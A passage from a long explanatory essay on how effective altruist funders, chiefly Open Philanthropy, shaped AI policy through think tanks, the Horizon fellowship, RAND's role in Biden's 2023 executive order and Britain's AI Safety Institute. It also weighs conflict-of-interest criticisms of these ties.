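Effective altruism reached governments mainly through grants for policy advice and through people who moved from the organisations it funded into public jobs. Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since November 2025) had been paying for advice to the American government for almost four years when FTX collapsed. News reports tend to call a group "linked" to the movement, which can mean that the group takes the movement's money, hires people from the movement, was founded by a current or former member, or merely has personal contacts in it.

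Three groups that started work in Washington in 2023 had different links to effective altruism. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money from Rethink Priorities, a think tank within the movement, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before to study AI governance. Eric Gastfriend, a co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had helped found an effective altruist student group at Harvard, but he told Matsakis that he was funding the new organisation entirely himself. Daniel Colson of the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had co-directed a project to start such student groups at every college. By 2023 he was distancing himself from the movement, and his institute's first donors were anonymous people in technology and finance.

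### Think tanks

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which advises officials on technology and national security. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky criticised it in 2012, evaluated the grant for Open Philanthropy.

*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains why the movement's largest funder supported the new centre in 2019. The funder expected people to demand more government action as AI improved, and wanted officials to have good advice by then. It also thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can feed an arms race. But it worried that the centre might draw regulators' attention to AI too soon.

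CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies. Open Philanthropy wrote that he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy. Most of the other founding staff it listed had made careers in government, intelligence, universities or business, among them a CIA specialist on Chinese science and a former chief judge of the military appeals court. One founding fellow, Ben Buchanan, later became President Biden's special adviser on AI. His link to the movement was a job at a think tank it funded, which does not show whether he shared its philosophy.

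Matheny left CSET for the Biden White House and in 2022 became head of RAND, a large research organisation that works mostly for the government. Open Philanthropy then began to support RAND. The first gift, in April 2023, was for Matheny to spend at his discretion, and later gifts came on the same terms, according to *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* by Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists what Matheny funded with the money: a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a fund for emerging technology research.

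| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million over five years |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million over three years |
| 2022 | Rethink Priorities, for AI governance | $2.7 million |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million |
| 2024–2025 | RAND, four more gifts | $16 million |

CSET received about $102 million in under three years, and RAND $32 million. The money mattered far more to CSET, which Open Philanthropy had created, than to RAND, which dates from the 1940s. CSET also found other donors. The Hewlett Foundation, which has no particular tie to the movement, gave CSET $3 million for work on AI and cybersecurity in March 2022, according to the foundation's *Georgetown University*.

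The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is more closely connected to the movement than either of them. It began in 2018 as a research group within Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford and became an independent non-profit in 2021, with Open Philanthropy among its main funders. It publishes research on how governments and companies could control advanced AI, and its fellowships train people who often go on to work in government or at AI companies. Toner was a research affiliate there before she joined CSET.

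### How the Horizon fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people who know about AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and pays them while they work there. It grew out of a programme that Open Philanthropy advertised in 2021 for people interested in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. Open Philanthropy told applicants that fellows in Congress would research policy, draft legislation, prepare for hearings and build coalitions. It planned to pay some fellows itself and others through a think tank or partner organisation. The first class, in 2022, had 15 fellows.

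Remco Zwetsloot ran that programme and then turned it into a separate non-profit. He had helped launch CSET, where he found it risky to hire people who knew the technology but had no policy experience. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said Open Philanthropy had incubated the fellowship and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class, but had left him to run it independently.

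Applicants answer written questions, give interviews and references, and do a short paid work test. Horizon says it does not screen them for ideology. Those selected train online part-time for about three months, learning how the federal government works and how to write a memo, and then meet for a weekend in Washington. Fellows then choose which host offices to approach, Horizon makes introductions and coaches them for interviews, and the office decides whether to take them. Junior fellows can only go to think tanks. A placement initially lasts six or twelve months and can run for up to two years in total.

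The host office supervises the fellow and sets the work, but Horizon pays the salary, so the office gets a full-time specialist for free. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists the pay for the 2027 class as $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. With stipends for benefits and professional development, a mid-level fellow costs Horizon at least $150,000 a year, before spending on training or staff.

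Only some of Horizon's donors are publicly known. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this, or 39%. Almost all the rest came through donor-advised funds, accounts at a charity from which donors recommend gifts. Tax filings name the charity that holds the account, not the donor, so they don't show how much of the remaining $18 million or so came from people in the movement. Other supporters include the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Packard Foundation. Horizon does not accept corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs, and Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that it turns down donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes.

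The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 covers these placements in federal agencies, but members' offices in Congress follow their own rules. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* attributed both the agency and congressional placements to the Act.

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a federal agency can borrow an employee from a university, a state government or what the regulations call an "other organization". The agency must first certify that the organisation is eligible, unless another agency has already done so, according to the Office of Personnel Management. Under regulations in the eCFR, the federal government's online code, a non-profit qualifies only if one of its principal functions is to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments or universities. An assignment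 can last up to two years at first. *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*, from the Partnership for Public Service, explains that the agency may pay all, some or none of the cost, so an outside organisation can cover the whole salary. Federal conflict-of-interest laws apply to the borrowed employee.

*Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*, older federal guidance archived in 2008, told agencies not to use the assignment programme to help people change careers and not to offer permanent jobs to people on assignment. Horizon, however, exists largely to help people change careers, and it reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles.

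The US House of Representatives bars members from supplementing their office budgets with private money, according to the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022). The committee makes an exception for fellows, whom outside organisations may sponsor if this gives no undue advantage to special interests. Members may choose their fellows but may not raise money for the programme that supplies them. They should also not assign fellows work that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor. The committee does not count fellows paid by an outside organisation as House employees.

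The rule about benefiting the sponsor is easy to apply to a bill that would give Horizon a grant, but harder to apply to a bill on computer chips that some of Horizon's donors want passed, because Horizon itself would gain nothing from it.

Many effective altruists favour strict limits on selling advanced chips to China, as do many conservatives who have never heard of the movement. The Examiner found that one Horizon fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had supported export controls, and that another, at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them, had researched how they might reduce risks where AI and biology meet. Neither case shows that the fellow changed the host's position. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who introduced a bill in 2025 to put American chip buyers ahead of foreign ones, had also hosted a Horizon fellow. His office did not answer when the Examiner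 asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

Much of the fellows' work has little to do with AI catastrophe. One helped run the health department's programme of free home COVID tests and masks, and others studied how to audit AI tools for equity or looked at Russia's biotechnology research. Some have published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service placed more than 80 fellows between 2022 and early 2026 and was then preparing another 35, its largest class so far, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and also reported placements at the Defense and Commerce departments and the White House. By comparison, TechCongress, an older fellowship that sends technologists to Congress, placed 15 people in 2026,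 according to its *Where They're Serving*.

### RAND and the Biden order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists fraud, discrimination, job losses and threats to national security among the dangers, and most of its provisions have nothing to do with losing control of AI. The law firm Covington's summary, *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), covers sections on patients, workers, consumers and students as well as safety testing and labels for AI-generated content.

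RAND contributed mainly to the reporting rule for the most powerful models. At an internal meeting in October, Matheny told staff that RAND's analyses had helped shape new limits on exports and "a key executive action" that the White House was about to take, according to the Washington Examiner. Politico obtained a recording of an internal RAND meeting and interviewed an AI researcher. In December it reported that Matheny, his colleague Jeff Alstott and other RAND staff had helped draft the reporting rule and other parts of the order, according to Best of AI's summary, *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*. Politico's source objected that RAND had recommended key provisions itself, rather than just helping officials carry out their own ideas. RAND's spokesman replied that RAND does research and shares it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting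 Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

There is good evidence that RAND took part, but much less on how much of the final text it wrote. Open Philanthropy's $10.5 million gift came in the month Biden signed the order, so it could hardly have paid for much of the drafting, though the $5.5 million gift from April could have. Matheny had also worked at the White House, which may have given him more access than any grant did. Until the end of 2023, he also sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, according to VentureBeat.

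The rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It applied to companies that trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. These companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do dangerous things.

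Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. At that theoretical speed, a cluster would reach the training threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of the time, at about a fifth of the training threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models.

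This rule gave officials information that only the companies had. Open Philanthropy had said in 2019 that it wanted governments to have roughly this information. The rule did not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model.

### Britain's summit and safety institute

In Britain, appointments mattered more than fellowships. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and afterwards his office named existential threats among the risks they had discussed. The government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. That spring Hogarth had urged companies in the *Financial Times* to slow the race towards what he called God-like AI. He shared the movement's worry about AI, but that alone doesn't show that he belonged to it.

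The taskforce also had closer links to the movement. Its advisory board included Paul Christiano, who had been one of the four technical advisers on Open Philanthropy's first MIRI grant and by then headed the Alignment Research Center. The board also included the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, a deputy national security adviser, and Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who had come to AI safety from mainstream AI research. The taskforce's first outside partners included Christiano's model-testing project, a commercial security firm, and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that Open Philanthropy funds. In the autumn the taskforce hired Jade Leung from OpenAI. She had earlier helped to found GovAI.

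Ideas from these circles also reached the policy agenda. In July 2023 researchers from GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published a long paper on regulating "frontier AI" models, which might develop dangerous abilities without warning. Leung was one of its main authors. The British government made frontier AI the subject of the summit it held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. It is hard to tell how much the paper influenced this choice, since company executives and some of the government's advisers had been making similar arguments.

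Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. At the summit, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, a permanent government body that would test advanced models before and after their release. Several leading companies agreed to let governments run such tests. Leung became the institute's chief technology officer and, in 2025, the prime minister's AI adviser.

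The United States announced its own institute during the summit. In April 2024 the institute made Christiano its head of AI safety. His connection to each government was either a job or advice that officials had sought.

### What outlasted the Biden administration

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, including the reporting rule, on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The 10²⁶ threshold remained in other rules, including a Californian law on frontier models passed that year. In June 2025 the Commerce Department kept the American institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more work on national security and American competitiveness. Britain's Labour government had already changed its institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February.

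Organisations outside government could continue their work without a president's approval. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $2.5 million for the same kinds of training and research as before, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. Horizon expanded and worked more with conservatives. In August 2026 it held a policy workshop in Washington with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. Past participants had gone on to the think tank's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship and to Horizon's own fellowship, according to Harvard University's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026).

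Some people who attended Horizon's workshop the previous year now work at or are affiliated with the White House science office, the renamed American institute or the House committee on competition with China. La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) cites this as evidence of the workshop's success. Attendance is a much weaker link than a fellowship, because Horizon does not pay these people's salaries and they may have taken their positions for reasons unrelated to the few days they spent at the workshop.

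Horizon also added programmes for people who did not fit its main fellowship. One, the Career Accelerator, meets online from September to May and offers advice and money to people moving into AI policy. Applicants can include undergraduates seeking funding for an internship and professionals who need support for three to twelve months between jobs, according to La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026).

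In July 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service recruited for an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends experienced people to executive-branch offices as quickly as possible to work on AI security. Pay starts at $170,000, or $250,000 for senior fellows (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*), while ordinary federal salaries top out just below $200,000. In 2023 Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon avoided paying so much that it would attract people unwilling to live on a government salary later. The new programme has a different purpose, which is to supply specialists whom agencies need at once, including people who have already worked in government.

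These programmes grew while the administration was attacking the movement by name. Nolan and Forlini reported that the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026. Weeks earlier, Horizon had been telling applicants that some of its alumni worked in that department.

### Lobbyists and journalists

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety registered its first federal lobbyist. Lobbying is easier to trace than most of the movement's work in Washington, because American law requires registered lobbyists to disclose their clients, the issues they work on and, every quarter, roughly how much money is involved. Think tank researchers who brief senators at their request, and fellows who draft bills for them, don't file these reports. The centre's lobbying arm later co-sponsored SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the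 governor vetoed in 2024. Open Philanthropy is connected to this work through its grants to the parent organisation, but those grants do not show that it chose or paid for any particular lobbying campaign.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism applies a model much like Horizon's to the press. It places reporters in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, *Time*, the *Guardian* and NBC News and pays their salaries. It had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Open Philanthropy is its largest donor. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports many AI safety projects, each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund also donated. The centre says that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write, and that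 it chooses fellows for their journalism and knowledge of AI, not their views.

The Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It did not compare them with other reporters covering AI, who also write about these subjects often. Its list of worrying stories includes deepfakes, chatbots that might encourage self-harm, prejudice in AI models and the energy that data centres use. Most of these issues have little to do with human extinction, and AI ethics researchers have been raising them for years.

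The funding can complicate a reporter's work. The fellow at NBC News, for example, covered accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its critics, including the Future of Life Institute. NBC told readers that the institute was a donor to the centre that paid the reporter.

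## The criticism that these ties are a conflict of interest

NBC told readers of that story who had helped to pay the reporter, but a bill in Congress doesn't disclose who paid the aides who worked on it. Critics of effective altruism say this hides a serious conflict of interest, even if no aide was dishonest. Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since November 2025) had personal and financial ties to AI companies and also paid for staff in offices that were writing rules for those companies. An ordinary citizen could not easily find this out.

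The charge was still current in September 2026, when Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of the company were backing organisations that warn about AI. "Ally" is a loose word here, because many of the movement's members work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, as Nolan and Forlini noted the same month, and so most people in AI safety know somebody at one of them.

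Whether a tie amounts to a conflict depends on what the person stood to gain or lose and what they were deciding. The conflict is actual if someone has a secondary interest and is already making or advising on a decision that it could sway. It is potential if the interest exists but the person is not yet involved in such a decision, or if the interest depends on something that may not happen. If two people only share friends, a funder or a philosophy, and neither gains from the other's decisions, they have an association rather than a conflict.

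### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced that it would give OpenAI, then a non-profit, $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this proposal.

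Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the funder expected most of the grant's benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for research on alignment and future policy problems.

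A short section of disclosures came at the end. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, now the president of Anthropic.

This was an actual conflict of interest. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, which was giving $30 million to OpenAI, where two of his housemates worked, one of them his future brother-in-law. Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were also in an awkward position, because they worked at OpenAI and Open Philanthropy had concluded, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two companies most worth getting close to. Open Philanthropy did not say whether the two advisers had given an opinion on their own employer, or whether Karnofsky had stood aside from any part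 of the decision.

In its defence, Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties itself, including who lived with whom, which few foundations do. It also took no equity in OpenAI, so it would not make money if OpenAI did well. The field was so small that anyone who knew enough to judge OpenAI's safety work was likely to know the people doing it, or to be one of them. This made the conflict hard to avoid, but it also made an outside opinion especially valuable.

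Within weeks, the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman raised a different objection, which disclosing the engagement did not address. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman 2017) described the grant as larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. This was correct, since those grants came to about $7.8 million for 2015 and 2016 and OpenAI was getting nearly four times as much. Hoffman argued that if the money did not matter much to OpenAI, which had very rich backers, then OpenAI must be getting something else, and the obvious candidate was an endorsement. A company racing to build powerful AI could now point to the main funder of AI safety as a supporter.

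The grant gave Open Philanthropy no stake in OpenAI's profits, so a law that favoured OpenAI would have earned the foundation nothing. Later critics often cite the grant as if it were an investment. The Chronicle of Philanthropy, for example, described the funder as an early backer of the company, which is true but easy to misread. By the autumn of 2023 the three years of payments were over and Karnofsky had left OpenAI's board. The critics had better evidence of a conflict in Anthropic, because Dustin Moskovitz had invested in it and Karnofsky had by then married its president.

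### Politico and the congressional fellows

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. They had come through the Horizon fellowship, which Open Philanthropy had incubated.

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), which summarised the investigation for Fortune, reported that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was relying on senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation. Each of the three had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House Science and Senate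 Commerce committees.

Bordelon's sources included specialists in government ethics, and many of the sources called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" where they might write new AI laws. "That is a conflict of interest," he said, in remarks the Washington Examiner later repeated.

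The argument has several steps, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The funder had ties to AI companies | Well documented, partly by the funder |
| Its money paid for fellows in offices working on AI rules | Well documented |
| The fellows worked on those rules | Documented in general, rarely for a particular bill |
| The rules could affect the companies' profits | True of many AI rules, in either direction |
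| The fellows' advice favoured the funder or the companies | Not shown |
| The public could not easily see the arrangement | Partly true |

Horizon published profiles of its fellows that named their host offices, so a determined reader could connect a senator's aide to Open Philanthropy. People who gave to Horizon through donor-advised funds are much harder to trace.

The critics have not shown that the fellows' advice was biased, but they would need to show this only if they were alleging corruption. For a conflict of interest, they need only show that a fellow had a secondary interest. Even this is hard, because Moskovitz and Karnofsky, who had the ties to Anthropic, were not advising senators. The fellows who were advising them had salaries that did not depend on Anthropic's success, and a fellow might not even have known who had invested in the company.

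A better version of the charge concerns the fellow's next job. Suppose a fellow has six months left in a Senate office and would like to move to a think tank that works on AI. Open Philanthropy funds several of the obvious employers, so the fellow has a reason not to recommend anything the funder would hate, even if nobody tells them not to. This is a potential conflict for most fellows, and it becomes an actual one when a fellow who is counting on such a job has to advise on something the funder cares about. The same problem arises wherever one donor dominates a field, whatever the donor believes.

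OpenAI pays its staff partly in stakes in the company. Blumenthal's fellow, who had worked there, would have had an actual conflict of interest if they still held a stake while working on AI licences. If they had given it up and did not plan to return to OpenAI, their past employment alone would not have been a conflict.

Stretton's description was also inaccurate in one respect. Horizon does not accept corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, and Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker funded by a Facebook fortune rather than by the AI industry.

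Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the funder and Horizon were separate. According to The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, he said that Horizon's founders had first worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up a legal entity and pay fellows themselves. He denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in selecting, training or placing fellows.

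Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told the Chronicle that fellows and their hosts decided what to work on. He had spent a few months at OpenAI as a contractor. When the Chronicle asked about fellows from big AI companies, he said that former employees were sometimes quite critical of them because of what they had seen there. That is plausible, and several of OpenAI's best-known critics used to work there.

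These replies address the suspicion that Open Philanthropy was giving fellows orders more than the concern that Horizon depended on its funding. Open Philanthropy had described this problem in 2017, in a footnote to its grant to OpenAI, where it said that a group that gets a high proportion of its money from one funder may become "accountable primarily to us". Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent non-profit, so the $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023 could pay for more than four years at that budget. A gift that large could make Horizon very reluctant to offend the donor, although it also meant that Horizon would not soon have to ask for more.

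A later article by Bordelon quoted an anonymous biosecurity researcher who called the movement's funders "an epic infiltration". But Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that people in government had been working on AI risks long before effective altruists arrived, and that anyone who thought officials were being duped was wrong. By then Beall ran a company that sold AI testing and training to governments, so he had a business interest in the subject.

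### Fellows paid for by Microsoft and Google

AI companies also supported fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has sent scientists to Congress since the 1970s, placed six AI specialists in Senate offices in 2023. Five AI companies, including Microsoft and Google, supported the programme, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*.

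The AAAS arrangement worked much like Horizon's. Donors funded a respectable non-profit, which paid specialists to work for senators who were considering AI laws. But the AAAS donors were the companies that those laws would regulate. Google and Microsoft could save money directly if a senator dropped a requirement for safety tests. Open Philanthropy's financial interest was slight by comparison, and came from its main donor's investments. Anyone who objects to Horizon because of its funding should object at least as strongly to the AAAS arrangement.

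Critics of the movement can reply that financial gain is not the only concern. A company may care about only three clauses in a bill, whereas a donor who fears human extinction cares about the whole direction of policy and may keep funding work on it for decades. This is a fair description, but it supports a concern about influence rather than a conflict of interest. Donors who want the law to reflect their beliefs are a normal part of politics, and the same description fits those who fund campaigns on environmental law or gun rights.

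The fellows in both programmes had, at most, a potential conflict of interest, which arose because their future careers could depend on people who were paying for their present jobs. An AAAS fellow, for example, might want to work at Google.

Companies also have cheaper ways to reach congressional staff. In 2026 a technology industry non-profit, the ITI Institute, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other firms. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the aides included staff for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. Congress was preparing AI legislation at the time, and the companies wanted that legislation to override state rules. A trip like this lasts a few days, while a fellowship lasts a year or more. The public can also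 look up the trip, because House rules require aides to disclose travel that outsiders pay for.

Lazzaro put the 2022 lobbying spending of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at nearly $69 million, more than twenty times what Open Philanthropy spent on that year's fellows. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million and Google $16.5 million, against $6 million for Anthropic and OpenAI together, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. These totals cover everything the companies lobby on, including taxes and privacy, and a dollar of lobbying buys less access than a dollar spent on a fellow who works in a senator's office all day. The comparison therefore shows that the movement spends relatively little in Washington, but not that it has little influence.

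Transformer, which itself gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, points out that Congress has few people who understand AI, which is relevant to all these programmes. Company-sponsored briefings fill the gap, and many of the best-informed people already work for the companies. Without the fellows, a senator's office would have less expertise and would probably rely more on lobbyists.

### RAND and the letter from the House Science Committee

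President Biden's October 2023 executive order gave much of the work on testing AI to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency known for careful measurement. NIST was to house the new US AI Safety Institute. NIST soon faced questions about who would get the research money.

On 14 December six members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from the office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, lists the signatories as the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and the Republican and Democratic leaders of two subcommittees. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that they wanted details of how the new institute would award money and who would oversee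 it. They also wrote that AI experts had "significant disagreement" over how to work on safety or even define it.

Their complaint was partly about procedure, because NIST was planning research grants without having announced a competition. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* traced the concern to one possible recipient, RAND. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) made the same connection and noted that RAND had helped shape the executive order.

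RAND had advised on an order that created work for NIST, and NIST was now considering paying RAND to do some of it. Federal contracting rules generally stop a company that writes the specifications for a contract from winning it, since the company could write them to suit itself. RAND's position was somewhat different, because it was a research organisation advising on a presidential order, and the money would have been a research grant rather than a supply contract. But the same worry applies, so this was a potential conflict of interest. An open competition judged by people with no connection to RAND would have dealt with most of it.

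Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023, and the involvement of effective altruism made the story more interesting to reporters. But the committee would have had the same reason to ask for a competition if a defence contractor had paid for the same research, or if RAND had used its own money.

Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had a clearer conflict. While RAND was advising on the reporting rule in Biden's order, he sat on the trust of Anthropic, one of the few companies the rule was meant to cover. Anthropic had set up the trust so that its members had no financial stake in the company, so his conflict was between two duties rather than over money, but it was still a conflict. Matheny left the trust about two months after Biden signed the order. Anthropic said he wanted to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, so both he and the company evidently saw the problem by then.

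NIST spokeswoman Jennifer Huergo confirmed that the agency had received the letter and said it would reply through the appropriate channels. On 19 December, NIST publicly asked outside experts and companies for advice on standards for testing AI models. It was unclear whether the letter had prompted this, according to a report that AIPressRoom republished. Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, thought neither effective altruism nor its opponents helped policymakers much. He told VentureBeat, "I invite anyone to try to push an ideological agenda", and said RAND was not set up to let them.

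The House Science Committee hosted some of Open Philanthropy's fellows that autumn, yet its leaders still signed the letter. This counts against the idea that fellows control the offices they join.

### Paul Christiano and the AI Safety Institute

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that staff and scientists at NIST had threatened to resign because the Commerce Department was expected to give Paul Christiano a senior job at the new institute. The report cited at least two anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the matter. The staff and scientists feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism could damage the institute's objectivity. One source said the department had rushed him through the hiring process without telling staff. The order to appoint him reportedly came from the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

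The evidence for the revolt is thin. Two anonymous sources can show that some people were angry, but not how many, or whether they worked on anything related to AI. The complaint about haste was at least procedural, and would apply to any candidate.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for one task the executive order gave NIST, studying whether AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. He could also see why NIST's scientists were apprehensive, because they were used to measuring things that exist and the government was asking them to evaluate hypothetical risks. He thought it would be a shame if the agency's best scientists left over one appointment, and that Raimondo should weigh that loss.

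Raimondo went ahead and named Christiano head of AI safety on 16 April, calling the new leadership team "the best in their fields", according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. She also appointed Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who had written a book criticising the power of wealthy philanthropists. Reich's appointment fits poorly with the claim that the movement was capturing the institute.

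The objection to Christiano's beliefs describes an association rather than a conflict of interest. A conflict requires a secondary interest, and an opinion about the job is not one. We expect a central banker to have views on inflation, and a public health official can believe that pandemics are the greatest danger facing humanity without having a conflict. Strong opinions can still make someone a bad appointment if those opinions lead them to ignore evidence or waste the agency's time on the wrong risks. Christiano's research record is better evidence of his judgement and competence in these respects than his friendships are.

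Christiano did have ties that raised a proper conflict question, but the anonymous complaints that VentureBeat reported were not about them. Like Matheny, he had been a trustee at Anthropic, and he stepped down in April 2024 to take the government job. He had also worked at OpenAI, and the model-testing project he had started was a possible partner for the institute. Under federal ethics rules, officials should normally stay out of specific matters in which an organisation they left within the past year, including as a trustee, is a party, unless their agency authorises them to take part. They also may not work on matters that affect their own investments. A test of an Anthropic model in the summer of 2024 would therefore have required Christiano either to stand aside or to get permission. Until such a matter came up, his conflict was only potential. Agencies usually settle these questions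 privately with their ethics lawyers, which protects the official's privacy but requires the public to trust the result.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The clearest financial conflict involved Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. The centre had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, and its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill. Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold tools for making AI models safer.

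According to the technology outlet Pirate Wires (2024), state senator Scott Wiener approached the centre about AI regulation. The centre then created a lobbying arm, partly because American law limits how much charities may lobby, and Wiener asked the new body to co-sponsor his bill. Pirate Wires believed that the lobbying arm had effectively written the bill. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the lobbying arm, said that it had given technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions.

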